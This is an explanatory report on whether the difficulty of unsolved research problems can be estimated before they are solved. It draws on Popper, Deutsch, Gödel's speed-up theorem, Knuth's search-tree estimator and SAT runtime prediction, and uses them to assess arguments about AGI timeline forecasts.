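# Can the difficulty of an unsolved problem be estimated in advance, and what follows for predictions about artificial general intelligence?

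## What it means to estimate the difficulty of an unsolved problem

People often claim that nobody can tell how hard a scientific or technical problem is until somebody has solved it. They say this about fusion power, cures for cancer and, very often, artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Some use the claim to dismiss forecasts that AGI is near, while others use it to warn that nobody can rule out AGI arriving soon.

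A commenter on an internet forum compares research on self-driving cars, clean energy and AI to crossing a maze, and thinks nobody can learn the maze's shape except by walking into it. A traveller sees the destination far off, measures the distance, adds a safety margin and expects to arrive in about a year. The traveller then runs into walls, follows a path to a dead end and has to walk back to the start.

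*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, describes a mechanism that would produce such a maze. Some obstacles stay hidden until people have overcome earlier ones. Self-driving cars had to cope with trash on the road before they could cover enough miles to meet emergency responders. Cancer researchers first needed drugs that attacked cancer cells, then found that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another, and only then understood that cancer is many diseases.

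These stories show that people cannot list the obstacles in advance, which is not quite enough to establish the claim. A programmer who has found a new bug after every fix can't say what the next one will be, but has good reason to expect another, and perhaps several.

### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that difficulty is unknowable in principle, so no skill, data or method could give anyone information about how hard a problem is before a solution exists. The maze comment, read literally, comes close to this. A single problem whose difficulty somebody judged correctly in advance, and on good grounds, would refute this version.

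A weaker version of the claim is that people are bad at judging difficulty in practice. We can test how bad they are by comparing forecasts with what happened. If researchers nearly always finish later than they expect, forecasters can improve their estimates by correcting for that. The forum thread with the maze also includes advice to expect progress to take much longer than it looks from the inside. That advice is reasonable, but it contradicts the claim that difficulty can't be estimated even in principle, because "much longer than it looks" is an estimate.

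The last version holds that a particular problem offers no basis for an estimate, because there are no similar solved problems to compare it with, no partial progress to measure, and no approach whose required effort anyone could work out. This can be true of some problems and not others, so general stories about the history of science do not show whether it is true of a given problem.

If difficulty were unknowable in principle, the other two versions would follow, but neither of them implies that it is unknowable. Forecasters could have a very poor record even if some problems offer plenty of evidence about their difficulty, and AGI could offer no such evidence even if people judge most other problems rather well. The three versions are easy to confuse in conversation because the same sentence expresses all of them.

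### Difficulty as an amount of resources

Claims about how hard a problem is can't be tested until "hard" is defined. This report defines a problem's difficulty as the amount of a specified resource (expert time, computation, money) that a specified kind of solver needs to solve it. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a 2014 post on how to choose between research problems, uses a simple model of this kind, in which each problem has a threshold, D, and is solved exactly when the resources people have put into it reach D. The post describes this as a simplification, since resources are not all alike and luck plays a part.

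According to the same post, giving a laptop to every child would be hard, but a planner could estimate the cost fairly well because the work consists of doing a known thing many times. By contrast, building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) and producing a machine superintelligence each need doing only once, and the post claims that nobody knows how difficult any of them is, even to within a factor of ten. Splitting such a problem into parts may not help much with the estimate, since one part can hold nearly all the difficulty.

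For example, suppose a mathematician ended a 1976 paper with a question that is still open fifty years later. Only two people have seriously attempted it, each for about a month.

The difficulty of an unsolved problem depends on who is trying to solve it. The only people who tried may have been two graduate students from another field, while a specialist nearby already knew the necessary technique. Something like this seems to have happened many times with the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, more than a thousand of which Thomas Bloom has collected in an online database. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind research agent on the 700 problems that the database then listed as open, and got correct and meaningful answers to 13. They judged that the right expert could easily have solved any of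 these, but no such expert had looked at them. Each would perhaps have taken that expert an afternoon, and longer for anyone else.

A problem's difficulty depends on the method as well as the solver. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, worked on Erdős problems with the language model GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to word the prompt as if the problem were easier. The wording changed how much work the same problem took with the same model.

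The exact wording of a question also affects its difficulty. Of the 200 candidate solutions that Feng and colleagues could grade definitively, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. A small error in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one, which matters when estimating the difficulty of a goal as loosely worded as AGI.

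### What difficulty is not

The age of a problem is a poor substitute for its difficulty, though a tempting one. The invented problem has been open for fifty years but has received only about two months of work. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports a related warning from the mathematician Terence Tao in January 2026, after GPT-5.2 Pro had solved Erdős problem 728 with little human help. Tao said that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that nobody ever seriously studied many of the easier ones. When one of these easier problems has been open for decades, lack of effort is the most likely reason.

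Even the word "open" tells us less than it seems to. In Bloom's database it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Eight of the 13 problems that Feng and colleagues dealt with already had solutions in the literature. One was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper by researchers who seem not to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem.

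It would also be a mistake to treat a neglected problem as easy. Perhaps only two people tried the 1976 question because it was dull, or perhaps forty others looked at it for ten minutes, saw no way to start and left no trace. A short record of attempts mostly means that there is little evidence, so the difficulty could be almost anything above the effort those two people put in.

Importance is also separate from difficulty, though people often confuse the two. Erdős attached prizes to many problems, from a token $10 or $25 up to thousands of dollars for those he considered "important or difficult", as Quanta Magazine put it. A large prize might therefore mark a deep question with a short answer, or a minor question that Erdős expected to be very hard. Importance affects how many people try a problem, and so how long an easy one can stay open. If the 1976 question had mattered to anyone,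 its fifty years open would be much stronger evidence of difficulty.

Finally, a problem may have no solution, in which case no amount of resources is enough. The threshold model assumes that a solution exists. When that is in doubt, we have to estimate both how likely the problem is to be solvable and how many resources it would take if it is. A false conjecture still counts as a solvable problem, since a disproof solves it. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, by finding a counterexample to a conjecture that most mathematicians had believed.

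### Ranking estimates, absolute estimates and bounds

"Estimating difficulty" covers three activities, and someone can manage one of them while failing at the others.

A ranking estimate is a judgment that one problem is harder than another, with no figure for either. Erdős confidently ranked finding the Ramsey number R(6,6) as harder than finding R(5,5), without estimating the years, dollars or machine hours either would take. R(5,5) is the smallest number of party guests that guarantees either five who all know each other or five who are all strangers, and R(6,6) is the same for six. Erdős imagined powerful aliens who threaten to destroy the Earth unless humanity gives them the value of R(5,5), and thought that humanity should put all its computers and mathematicians to work on it. If the aliens asked for R(6,6), he thought humanity should try to destroy them instead.

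An absolute estimate gives a figure, a range or a probability distribution for the effort or time that a problem will take. In 2011 David Dalrymple, a researcher working towards a computer simulation of a nematode worm's brain, wrote of being "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. It was still open in 2025, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025). Because the forecast included a date, anyone could check that it was wrong. By contrast, when David Hilbert published a list of open problems in 1900, he called the proof needed for the seventh "very difficult". Alexander Gelfond had settled it by 1934, according to Scientific American, while the sphere-packing question in the eighteenth, which had seemed more direct, was not settled until the end of the century. It is hard to say whether Hilbert was wrong about the seventh, because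 "very difficult" has no unit and he may have had thirty-four years in mind.

A bound is a reason to think that a problem needs at least, or at most, a certain amount of effort. The two failed attempts on the 1976 question give a weak lower bound of one month for a similar solver working the same way. They don't show that such a solver needs more than two months, since the second person may have repeated the first one's steps. Upper bounds usually come from a slow method that is sure to work. Mathematicians have shown that R(5,5) lies between 43 and 46, so a computer could in theory find the exact value by checking every possible pattern of acquaintance among 45 guests, and then among 44 and 43. For 45 guests there are 990 pairs and 2^990 patterns, or about 10^298. This is a valid upper bound on the computation needed, but it is too large to help anyone find the answer.

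So for R(5,5) Erdős had a ranking and an upper bound, but no real absolute estimate. For the 1976 question, the two attempts give only a lower bound. Absolute estimates for two problems also rank them if the ranges don't overlap. But if one problem might take from a month to a century and the other from a year to a millennium, we can't tell from the estimates alone which is harder. Evidence that people are poor at one of these tasks is therefore not evidence that they are poor at all three.

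Predicting when a problem will be solved requires estimating how much time people will spend on it, as well as the absolute effort it needs. Suppose the 1976 question needs twelve months of a mathematician's time. At the pace of the past fifty years, two months of work per half-century, solving it would take three hundred years, but it would take only one year if a mathematician started working on it full-time tomorrow.

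### Two opposite arguments about AGI

A timeline prediction is a date, a range or a probability distribution for the arrival of AGI. A forecaster can make one without a confident view of what is missing. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an older forum post, gives a 3–10% chance of AGI within about 10 to 15 years, a further 40–45% over the following 45 years or so, and a long tail after that. Yet its author says they do not know how many new insights AGI would need.

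Much of the disagreement over such predictions depends on the argument from ignorance, the inference that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. Hinton (2018) distinguishes two uses of this argument. It is a fallacy when used as a deduction, since a lack of evidence against a proposition does not prove it, but it may be a good argument when used as defeasible reasoning, which new evidence can overturn. For example, listing a problem as open because a search found no solution is reasonable if the search was thorough, though the listing will sometimes be wrong.

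People who want to dismiss forecasts of early AGI can put the claim about difficulty to work like this:

1. AGI requires solutions to several research problems that nobody has yet solved.
2. Nobody can tell how hard an unsolved problem is until somebody has solved it.
3. So nobody can tell how long the problems on the way to AGI will take.
4. Anyone who forecasts that AGI is near relies on an estimate of how long they will take.
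5. So forecasts that AGI is near have no basis.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an argument similar to the first three steps. It names six problems: hierarchical planning (breaking a task into nested smaller tasks), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. The author argues that it is hard to predict how long each will take because progress in basic science is hard to predict, and that choosing between 30, 60, 90 and 120 years is impossible "in a quite fundamental sense". The author still thinks AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years.

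The opposite argument comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A version of it, simplified from Yudkowsky (2017), *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, runs:

1. To know that AGI is decades away, a person would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to obtain.
2. Nobody can tell how hard an unsolved problem is until somebody has solved it.
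3. So nobody knows that AGI is decades away.
4. So nobody can rule out that AGI is near, and people should prepare for it now.

Yudkowsky words the second step more carefully, saying that insight of that kind is "unlikely to be available until the puzzle is complete". He also doesn't claim to know that AGI is imminent. He expects that after the next breakthrough, people still won't know how many more they need.

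## Is difficulty unknowable in principle? Arguments from philosophy and mathematics

Both arguments about AGI depend on the claim that nobody can tell how hard an unsolved problem is. The best support for that claim would be a proof that no amount of data could make such knowledge possible. Several philosophers have argued something close to this about future knowledge in general, and some theorems about mathematical proofs seem to support the same conclusion.

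### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted to refute what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which we can foretell how society will develop. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper reduced his case to five steps. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, examines each of them. Slightly simplified, they run:

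1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails.

Few people would dispute that knowledge influences history. McDonough gives the discovery of antibiotics as an example, and uses Thomas Malthus to show how the conclusion follows. Malthus expected population to outgrow the food supply, making mass starvation inevitable, and could not have known what people would later learn about farming and population control. But the example also partly counts against the conclusion, because Malthus went wrong by reasoning as if knowledge would not grow. A contemporary who expected farming to keep improving, without knowing how, would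 have made a better forecast.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper found this convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows at all, people can't already have today what they will only learn tomorrow. He admitted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had one. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post that quotes the preface at length, the proof was supposed to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Popper published the proof in *The Open Universe* in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains how he extended the result from single predictors to whole societies, which therefore cannot scientifically predict their own future knowledge.

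Popper's argument limits what people can predict about their own results, but it does not rule out prediction by outsiders. A teacher who already knows a proof, for example, can judge fairly well how long a class will need to find it. When nobody has solved a problem, nobody can judge its difficulty from knowing the answer. Popper's argument does not address whether someone who lacks the answer can still say something about the effort needed to find it.

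Popper also claimed less than people who borrow his argument tend to. He distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"), and thought that most predictions in natural science are conditional. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repetitive.

An estimate of difficulty is a conditional prediction, for example that a specialist will probably solve a question if they work on it for a year. A predicted date for AGI is unconditional, since it also depends on how much money and labour people will put in. By Popper's own criteria, predicting the date is therefore harder to justify than estimating the difficulty.

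However, Popper wanted conditional predictions to rest on scientific laws, and no law relates research effort to discoveries. There are only trends, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that no prediction can rest on a trend, because a trend may change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. This is a fair warning to anyone who extrapolates from past AI progress. But Popper didn't deny that watching trends is useful in practice, and a forecaster can allow for a possible reversal by giving a wider range or a lower probability.

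### Inventing the wheel in order to predict it

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives a memorable version of the argument, which MacIntyre credits to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because it has just been invented. Predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and for a radically new concept, that amounts to inventing it.

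MacIntyre restricts this to *radically* new concepts because people can sometimes describe an invention before it exists. Jules Verne, for example, wrote about flying machines before anyone built an aeroplane. MacIntyre argues that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two concepts, so a flying machine was new but not radically new.

By the same test, AGI is not a radically new concept, because it combines machines and human cognitive abilities, and people know what both are. Building it may well require concepts that nobody has yet, in which case no forecaster can describe today how it will be built. But estimating the effort is a different task from describing the method. The Stone Age speaker could have said, "People hate dragging stones, and within twenty generations somebody will find an easier way," without mentioning a rim, hub or axle. That forecast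 would be coherent, though it might be poor, since the speaker had seen very few inventions to learn from.

Later in the same chapter, MacIntyre himself lists things we can predict about social life from statistical regularities. One is that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. He adds that we can know such regularities without knowing their causes. This regularity relates effort to the time a solution takes, and people can know it without having the solution.

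### Knowing that a discovery will come

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher sees no inherent problem in predicting *that* somebody will make a certain discovery, but he argues that we can't know its nature in advance, because if we could predict discoveries in detail, we could make them now.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the example of some people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. The article's main objection to Popper is that if "future knowledge" means things that people will know later and don't know now, then by definition we don't know any of it now. This does not stop anyone from correctly predicting what people will come to accept, since a successful prediction falls outside the definition.

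The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know the right answer to a question they don't know the right answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that history is full of knowledge that nobody anticipated, and says we should expect this to continue. But it bases this expectation on a good conjecture from past experience, which is a much weaker claim than the logical impossibility Popper asserted.

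Philosophers have disagreed about the argument. Peter Urbach concluded in a 1978 paper that none of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid. Eerik Lagerspetz reconstructed the argument in 2004 and defended it against some of its critics, but also concluded that it depends on a weak form of historicism. This may be because Popper, to show that the future is unpredictable, has to assume that knowledge will keep growing and changing society. Those assumptions are already predictions about future knowledge, though not about its content.

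It may also be possible to predict what type of knowledge people will acquire. A forecaster might expect better batteries, for example, without predicting their chemistry. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995), a paper on the political consequences of Popper's view, cites a defence of social prediction along these lines by Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger.

The effort needed to find a solution depends on what the solution is, but it can sometimes be estimated without knowing the solution. Suppose someone has completely forgotten the combination to a lock with four dials of ten digits each. There are only 10,000 combinations, so trying one per second would take less than three hours, and about half that on average.

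The owner can make this estimate because the possible answers are known and there is a guaranteed way to check them all. Often neither is true of research, but an estimate can also be based on records of similar cases. Life insurers don't know what any particular customer will die of, and the time of death depends on the cause, but records of similar people still let them set sensible prices. Whether unsolved problems have a comparable record is an empirical question.

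Rescher has a stronger argument on the other side. Nobody can compare known science with all the science still to come, because nobody has a measure of the total. Geologists can estimate how much oil remains undiscovered because they know the size of the Earth and how much of it they have explored. Rescher seems right about science as a whole, but a named problem is better defined. A proof or a counterexample would settle the Goldbach conjecture, and mathematicians could check either. However, a proof may require mathematics that does not exist yet, and the work needed to reach it may be as hard to estimate as the total that Rescher describes.

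Rescher also explains that some estimate is nearly always available because we can gain confidence by giving up precision. We can estimate that a tree is about 25 feet tall, be quite sure that it is within 5 feet of that, and be completely certain that it is between an inch and 100 yards. Similarly, someone could safely say that an economical fusion reactor will take between a week and a hundred thousand years of further work, but that range is too wide to plan with. For the hardest problems, the dispute is about whether a justified range can be narrow enough to be useful.

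### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, revived the argument and extended it to probabilities. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he uses "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can know yet. Forecasts that depend on the content of future discoveries are prophecies in this sense.

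Deutsch contrasts Russian roulette with the future of civilization. A person who knows how the gun works and how many chambers it has can list the outcomes and calculate the odds. The future of civilization depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet, so people can't list the possible outcomes, and Deutsch concludes that they can't assign probabilities to them either. If that is correct, "there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2040" is no better justified than "AGI will arrive in 2040".

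In a 2012 Aeon essay, Deutsch applied this reasoning to AGI. He argued that AGI requires a philosophical breakthrough, an explanation of how minds create new explanations, which improving existing programs will not produce. He also thought it plausible that the breakthrough needs only one idea, though it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had. On this view, no one can be confident that AGI is near or far, because the missing idea could come next year or in several centuries.

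In his later essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch gave another reason why AGI is so hard to specify. Programmers can test whether an ordinary program does its job. Deutsch thinks that an AGI has no fixed criterion of success, because it must be free to choose and revise its own goals, and that making one would be more like raising a child than like other programming. Defining difficulty as the resources needed to reach a solution assumes that people can say what counts as a solution. If Deutsch is right, that assumption is doubtful for AGI.

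However, Deutsch accepts that people could recognise general intelligence in at least some cases. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* describes a test that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put to Deutsch. Suppose a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch said that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. A forecaster could therefore predict a date for that event, though the prediction might be inaccurate.

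In the same 2019 essay, Deutsch also writes that nobody could prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think, except by running it. This claim is easy to misapply because it concerns the thoughts of an AGI that already exists, not the difficulty of building one. It could be true even if the cost of building the AGI were known exactly.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person revises as evidence comes in. On this view, a person can assign a probability without a list of equally likely outcomes or a history of repeated trials.

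We can estimate how likely a person thinks an event is by offering them a choice of bets. Suppose Deutsch could win $100 if somebody builds an AGI by next Tuesday, or $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Presumably he would choose the coin, which would mean he thinks AGI by then is less than 50% likely. If he would also prefer to bet on drawing one particular card from a full pack, he thinks its probability is below 1 in 52. By changing the dates and the odds, we could work out a rough probability distribution from his choices, even if he says that there isn't one.

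Deutsch has a good answer to part of this. The bets reveal what a person would do, but a person may choose for bad reasons, so the resulting number could still be a prophecy, based on nothing but the need to say something. Deutsch also objects that Bayesian updating cannot create new ideas. It can only adjust the weights on guesses that people already have, and the correct theory of intelligence may not be among them.

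I think the last objection is much weaker when applied to difficulty. We can list every amount of effort that AGI might take, even though we can't list every idea that might lead to it. It could take less than a thousand expert-years, between a thousand and a million, more than a million, or infinitely many because it is impossible. One of these must be true whatever the missing idea turns out to be, although we may assign them the wrong probabilities.

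Deutsch's claim would also rule out estimates that people routinely make successfully. Clinical trials create new knowledge, since nobody knows beforehand whether the drug works. Yet drug companies know that only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, and they budget accordingly. Deutsch could reply that drug trials resemble each other, while a breakthrough in understanding minds resembles nothing else. That may be so, but then the disagreement is about whether AGI has a useful reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to predict from, and the need for new knowledge doesn't settle that.

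### No formula can bound the length of every proof

MacIntyre's second argument came from mathematics. He considered a program that examines the current state of number theory and names some statements that mathematicians will prove within the next ten years. He held that the program would need a general procedure for telling provable statements from unprovable ones. The logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists, so MacIntyre concluded that the future of mathematics is unpredictable as a matter of logic.

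The theorem is correct, and a related result concerns difficulty directly. In a formal system, a proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows fixed rules, so a computer can check it. The length of the shortest proof is one crude measure of how hard a statement is. It would be very convenient to have a formula that takes the length of a *statement* and returns a maximum length for its shortest *proof*, if it has one. No computable formula can do this for a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic. The reasoning is short:

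1. Suppose there were such a formula, f. Every provable statement with n symbols would then have a proof with at most f(n) symbols.
2. Take any statement, count its symbols and calculate f(n).
3. Have a computer write out every string of up to f(n) symbols. There are finitely many, so it will finish eventually.
4. Have it check whether any of these strings is a proof of the statement.
5. If one is, the statement is provable. If none is, the statement has no proof at all, because any provable statement would have had one on the list.
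6. The computer could therefore decide, for every statement, whether it is provable. Church's theorem says that this is impossible, so f cannot exist.

Church's theorem is closely connected to Alan Turing's result, also from 1936, that no program can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. If a program stops, a written record of its run proves that it stops. If it never stops, a system that proves only true statements about programs cannot prove that it stops. So a machine that could always tell whether a statement is provable in such a system could also tell whether any given program stops.

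For any computable function f(n), such as n squared, 2 to the power n, or a tower of a thousand exponents, some provable statement with n symbols has no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer. There are infinitely many of these exceptions. If there were only finitely many, we could raise the function's values at their lengths and get a computable bound that holds for every provable statement, which is impossible.

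### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Kurt Gödel announced a related theorem in the same year. A stronger system, such as one that lets mathematicians reason about sets of numbers as well as single numbers, can prove new statements. Gödel found that it also gives drastically shorter proofs of some statements that the weaker system could already prove. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many such statements whose shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than f(n), where n is the length of the shortest proof in the stronger system.

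Gödel counted the lines of a proof, but the idea is easier to see with symbols. Call the weaker system T, and consider this statement:

*This statement has no proof in T with fewer than 10^100 symbols.*

Gödel's methods make it possible to express such a sentence in arithmetic. If the sentence had a proof that short, it would be false, and checking that proof would give a proof in T of the sentence's denial. T would then prove both the sentence and its denial, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the sentence is true and has no short proof in T.

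The sentence does have a long proof in T, which checks each of the finitely many strings with fewer than 10^100 symbols and confirms that none is a proof of the sentence. This proof is too long to fit in the universe. But a stronger system that can use the fact that T is consistent can prove the sentence with the argument in the previous paragraph, which would take perhaps a few pages when fully formalised. Replacing 10^100 with some vastly larger number adds very little to the short proof, since we can describe enormous numbers in a few symbols.

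That sentence is artificial, but the effect also occurs with statements that look like ordinary combinatorics. The logician Harvey Friedman found statements about finite trees whose proofs in some fairly strong systems need more symbols than anyone could ever write, though they have short proofs in a stronger system.

Gödel's theorem implies that the effort needed to solve a problem with today's methods is only an upper bound on its difficulty, because a new way of reasoning can reduce that effort by a factor that nobody can limit in advance. An engineer's calculation that the known approach would take a million years therefore doesn't rule out a much faster one.

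### What the theorems leave open

Church's theorem shows that no single method can determine, for every statement, whether it is provable. MacIntyre's argument needs a much stronger claim, closer to saying that no method works for any statement, because his imaginary program had to name only *some* of the statements that mathematicians will prove. Church's theorem doesn't rule out a program that prints correct additions of hundred-digit numbers, and those include provable statements that nobody has written down before. MacIntyre acknowledged that his argument relied on a premise from "an area of some logical controversy", and said that he was not offering a strict proof of unpredictability.

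General bounds also exist for some whole branches of mathematics. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a mechanical procedure can settle every statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. Later researchers found that, in the worst case, the time this takes must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to a power that is itself exponential in the length of the statement, and that a known procedure needs only one more level of exponentials. These limits are too large to be much use in practice, but people can calculate them before settling any particular statement.

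Likewise, the proof-length theorem rules out only a formula that is guaranteed to give a correct maximum proof length. It doesn't exclude an estimator that is right in nine cases out of ten for the kinds of statements mathematicians study, and such an estimator would be very useful.

Finally, length isn't the same as difficulty. A proof may be hundreds of pages of routine checking, or one page that takes a century to find. A forgotten twenty-character password takes seconds to write down but is hard to work out. A more realistic measure of difficulty would measure the work of searching for the answer, and computer scientists can estimate the size of some searches before carrying them out.

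### Knuth's estimate of the size of a search

Many puzzles can be solved by building an answer step by step and going back whenever a partial answer fails. The possible choices form a tree in which each node is a partial answer and each branch is a way of extending it. A full search may visit billions of nodes, so it helps to know the size of the tree before starting.

In 1975 the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a simple way to estimate the number of nodes in a search tree. A program starts at the top, counts the available branches, follows one at random and repeats this until there are no more. The estimate assumes that every node on a level has the same number of branches as the one visited. If there were 2 branches at the first node and 3 at the second, the tree would have 1 node at the top, 2 on the next level and 2 × 3 = 6 on the one below. The program adds up the nodes on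 all levels, repeats the random walk many times and averages the totals.

Consider a tree with 8 nodes. The top node leads to A and B. B is a dead end. A leads to A1, A2 and A3, of which only A1 goes any further, to two final nodes. Someone who can't see the whole tree will get one of three results from each walk:

| Route of the walk | Chance | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| To B | 1/2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
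| To A, then A2 or A3 | 1/3 | 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 |
| To A, then A1, then a final node | 1/6 | 1 + 2 + 6 + 12 = 21 |

No single walk gives the right answer, but the average estimate, weighted by each walk's probability, is 3/2 + 9/3 + 21/6 = 8, which is correct. The average is correct for every finite tree. A walk is less likely to reach a node behind many branches, but Knuth's multiplication gives that node more weight by the same factor, so each node adds 1 to the average.

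The method has a weakness that also matters for research. In a tree whose top node has 1,000 branches, with 999 dead ends and one branch leading to a million further nodes, almost every walk gives an estimate of 1,001. After 100 walks there is still about a 90% chance of having missed the large branch, in which case all 100 estimates agree and are far too low. The average would converge on the true size with enough walks, but 100 is too few. Similarly, when one part of a research project holds nearly all the difficulty, a small sample can miss that part and make the project look easier than it is.

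Even so, this is enough to refute the claim that difficulty is unknowable in principle. When the branches are reasonably even, a programmer can estimate how much computation an unfinished search needs, on good grounds, before anyone knows the answer.

### Predicting how long a solver will take

Researchers have also learned to predict running times from the features of a problem. Much of this work concerns satisfiability, the task of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true." Engineers use it for tasks such as checking computer chips. Problems of the same size can differ enormously in difficulty, and even the fastest known methods take a very long time on the hardest ones.

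One useful feature is the number of conditions per variable. When researchers generate random problems with three variables in each condition, the hardest ones cluster around 4.26 conditions per variable. Problems with far fewer conditions have many solutions, so a program soon finds one, while those with far more lead quickly to contradictions, so the program can show that no solution exists. A problem with 200 variables and about 850 conditions is therefore likely to be harder than one with as many variables but only 400 conditions, and we can say so without trying to solve either.

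More elaborate models predict a solver's running time from dozens of features, such as the size of the problem, the pattern of connections between its variables, and what happens in the first few seconds of a run. Researchers build these models by running the solver on thousands of problems and fitting a statistical model to the recorded times. Frank Hutter, Lin Xu, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown compared many such models in 2014 and found that they could often predict running times well on new problems similar to the ones they had learned from. SATzilla, a system that uses such predictions to choose a solver for each problem, won several medals in an international competition in 2007.

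The difficulty of open research questions is harder to judge than in these cases. A running-time study tests a fixed program, whereas researchers invent new methods as they go, and Gödel's theorem shows how much difference a new method can make. The program's next problem also resembles thousands it has already solved. With open questions, people have already solved the ones that were easy, so a record of solved problems will tend to make the remaining ones look easier than they are.

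Knuth's method also needs a tree whose branches can be counted at every step. A mathematician at the start of a problem usually can't list the possible next moves, let alone choose among them at random. For some famous problems, though, mathematicians have barrier results, which are proofs that a whole family of known methods cannot work.

AI systems have narrowed one of these gaps. The trial that Feng and colleagues ran on open Erdős problems is much closer to a running-time study, because it tested one solver on many problems and recorded an outcome for each. In principle, somebody could look for features that separate the problems the agent solved from the rest, but it solved so few that this would be hard. For nearly all the others, we know only that the problem needs more than this agent could do with the computation it had, not how much more.

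## What can be known about a problem's difficulty before it is solved

In *The Purpose of Proofs* (March 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that "you don't know the hardness of a proof until you find it". Even then, he wrote, the proof gives only an upper bound on the hardness, because somebody may later find a simpler one. Three months later, in the Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem*, he wrote that he did not believe any person or machine would settle P versus NP, the best-known question in his field, within his lifetime.

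These two statements are compatible if someone can have good reasons for a belief about difficulty without knowing it is true. Some kinds of reasons have turned out to be much better than others.

Fortnow had in mind P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, give the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed group in a moment by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group.

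### Failed attempts

As with the invented 1976 question, serious failed attempts support a lower bound, but attempts that repeat the same idea add little to it.

For example, a 2-by-2 grid of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. For larger grids, both are calculated from all the products that use one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them from the other half. A computer can find the determinant of a 30-by-30 grid with about 9,000 multiplications. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to find the permanent.

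For decades, nobody could prove that finding the permanent of an n-by-n grid takes more than about n² steps, hardly more than it takes to read the grid. Aaronson reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (August 2026) that an OpenAI model had raised this bound by a slowly growing factor. A reader, Robert, commented that the proof merely applied a method from the 1980s, and that anyone working in the area would probably have got a similar bound if asked. Aaronson replied that this made it even stranger that the bound had not improved for so long, since the problem was very famous.

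If Robert is right, people can fail to solve even a famous problem for a long time without putting much serious effort into the missing step.

### Reductions

A reduction converts any case of one problem into a case of another, so that solving the second also solves the first. If the conversion takes little computation, the reduction mathematically proves that the second problem can't be much easier than the first, which gives an estimate of how the two rank in difficulty.

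Reductions can also explain past failures. Mathematicians once wondered whether they could compute permanents by changing some of the signs in a grid and then taking the determinant. This works for a 2-by-2 grid, where changing b to −b turns the determinant, ad − bc, into the permanent, ad + bc. Gábor Szegő proved that no such rule works for larger grids.

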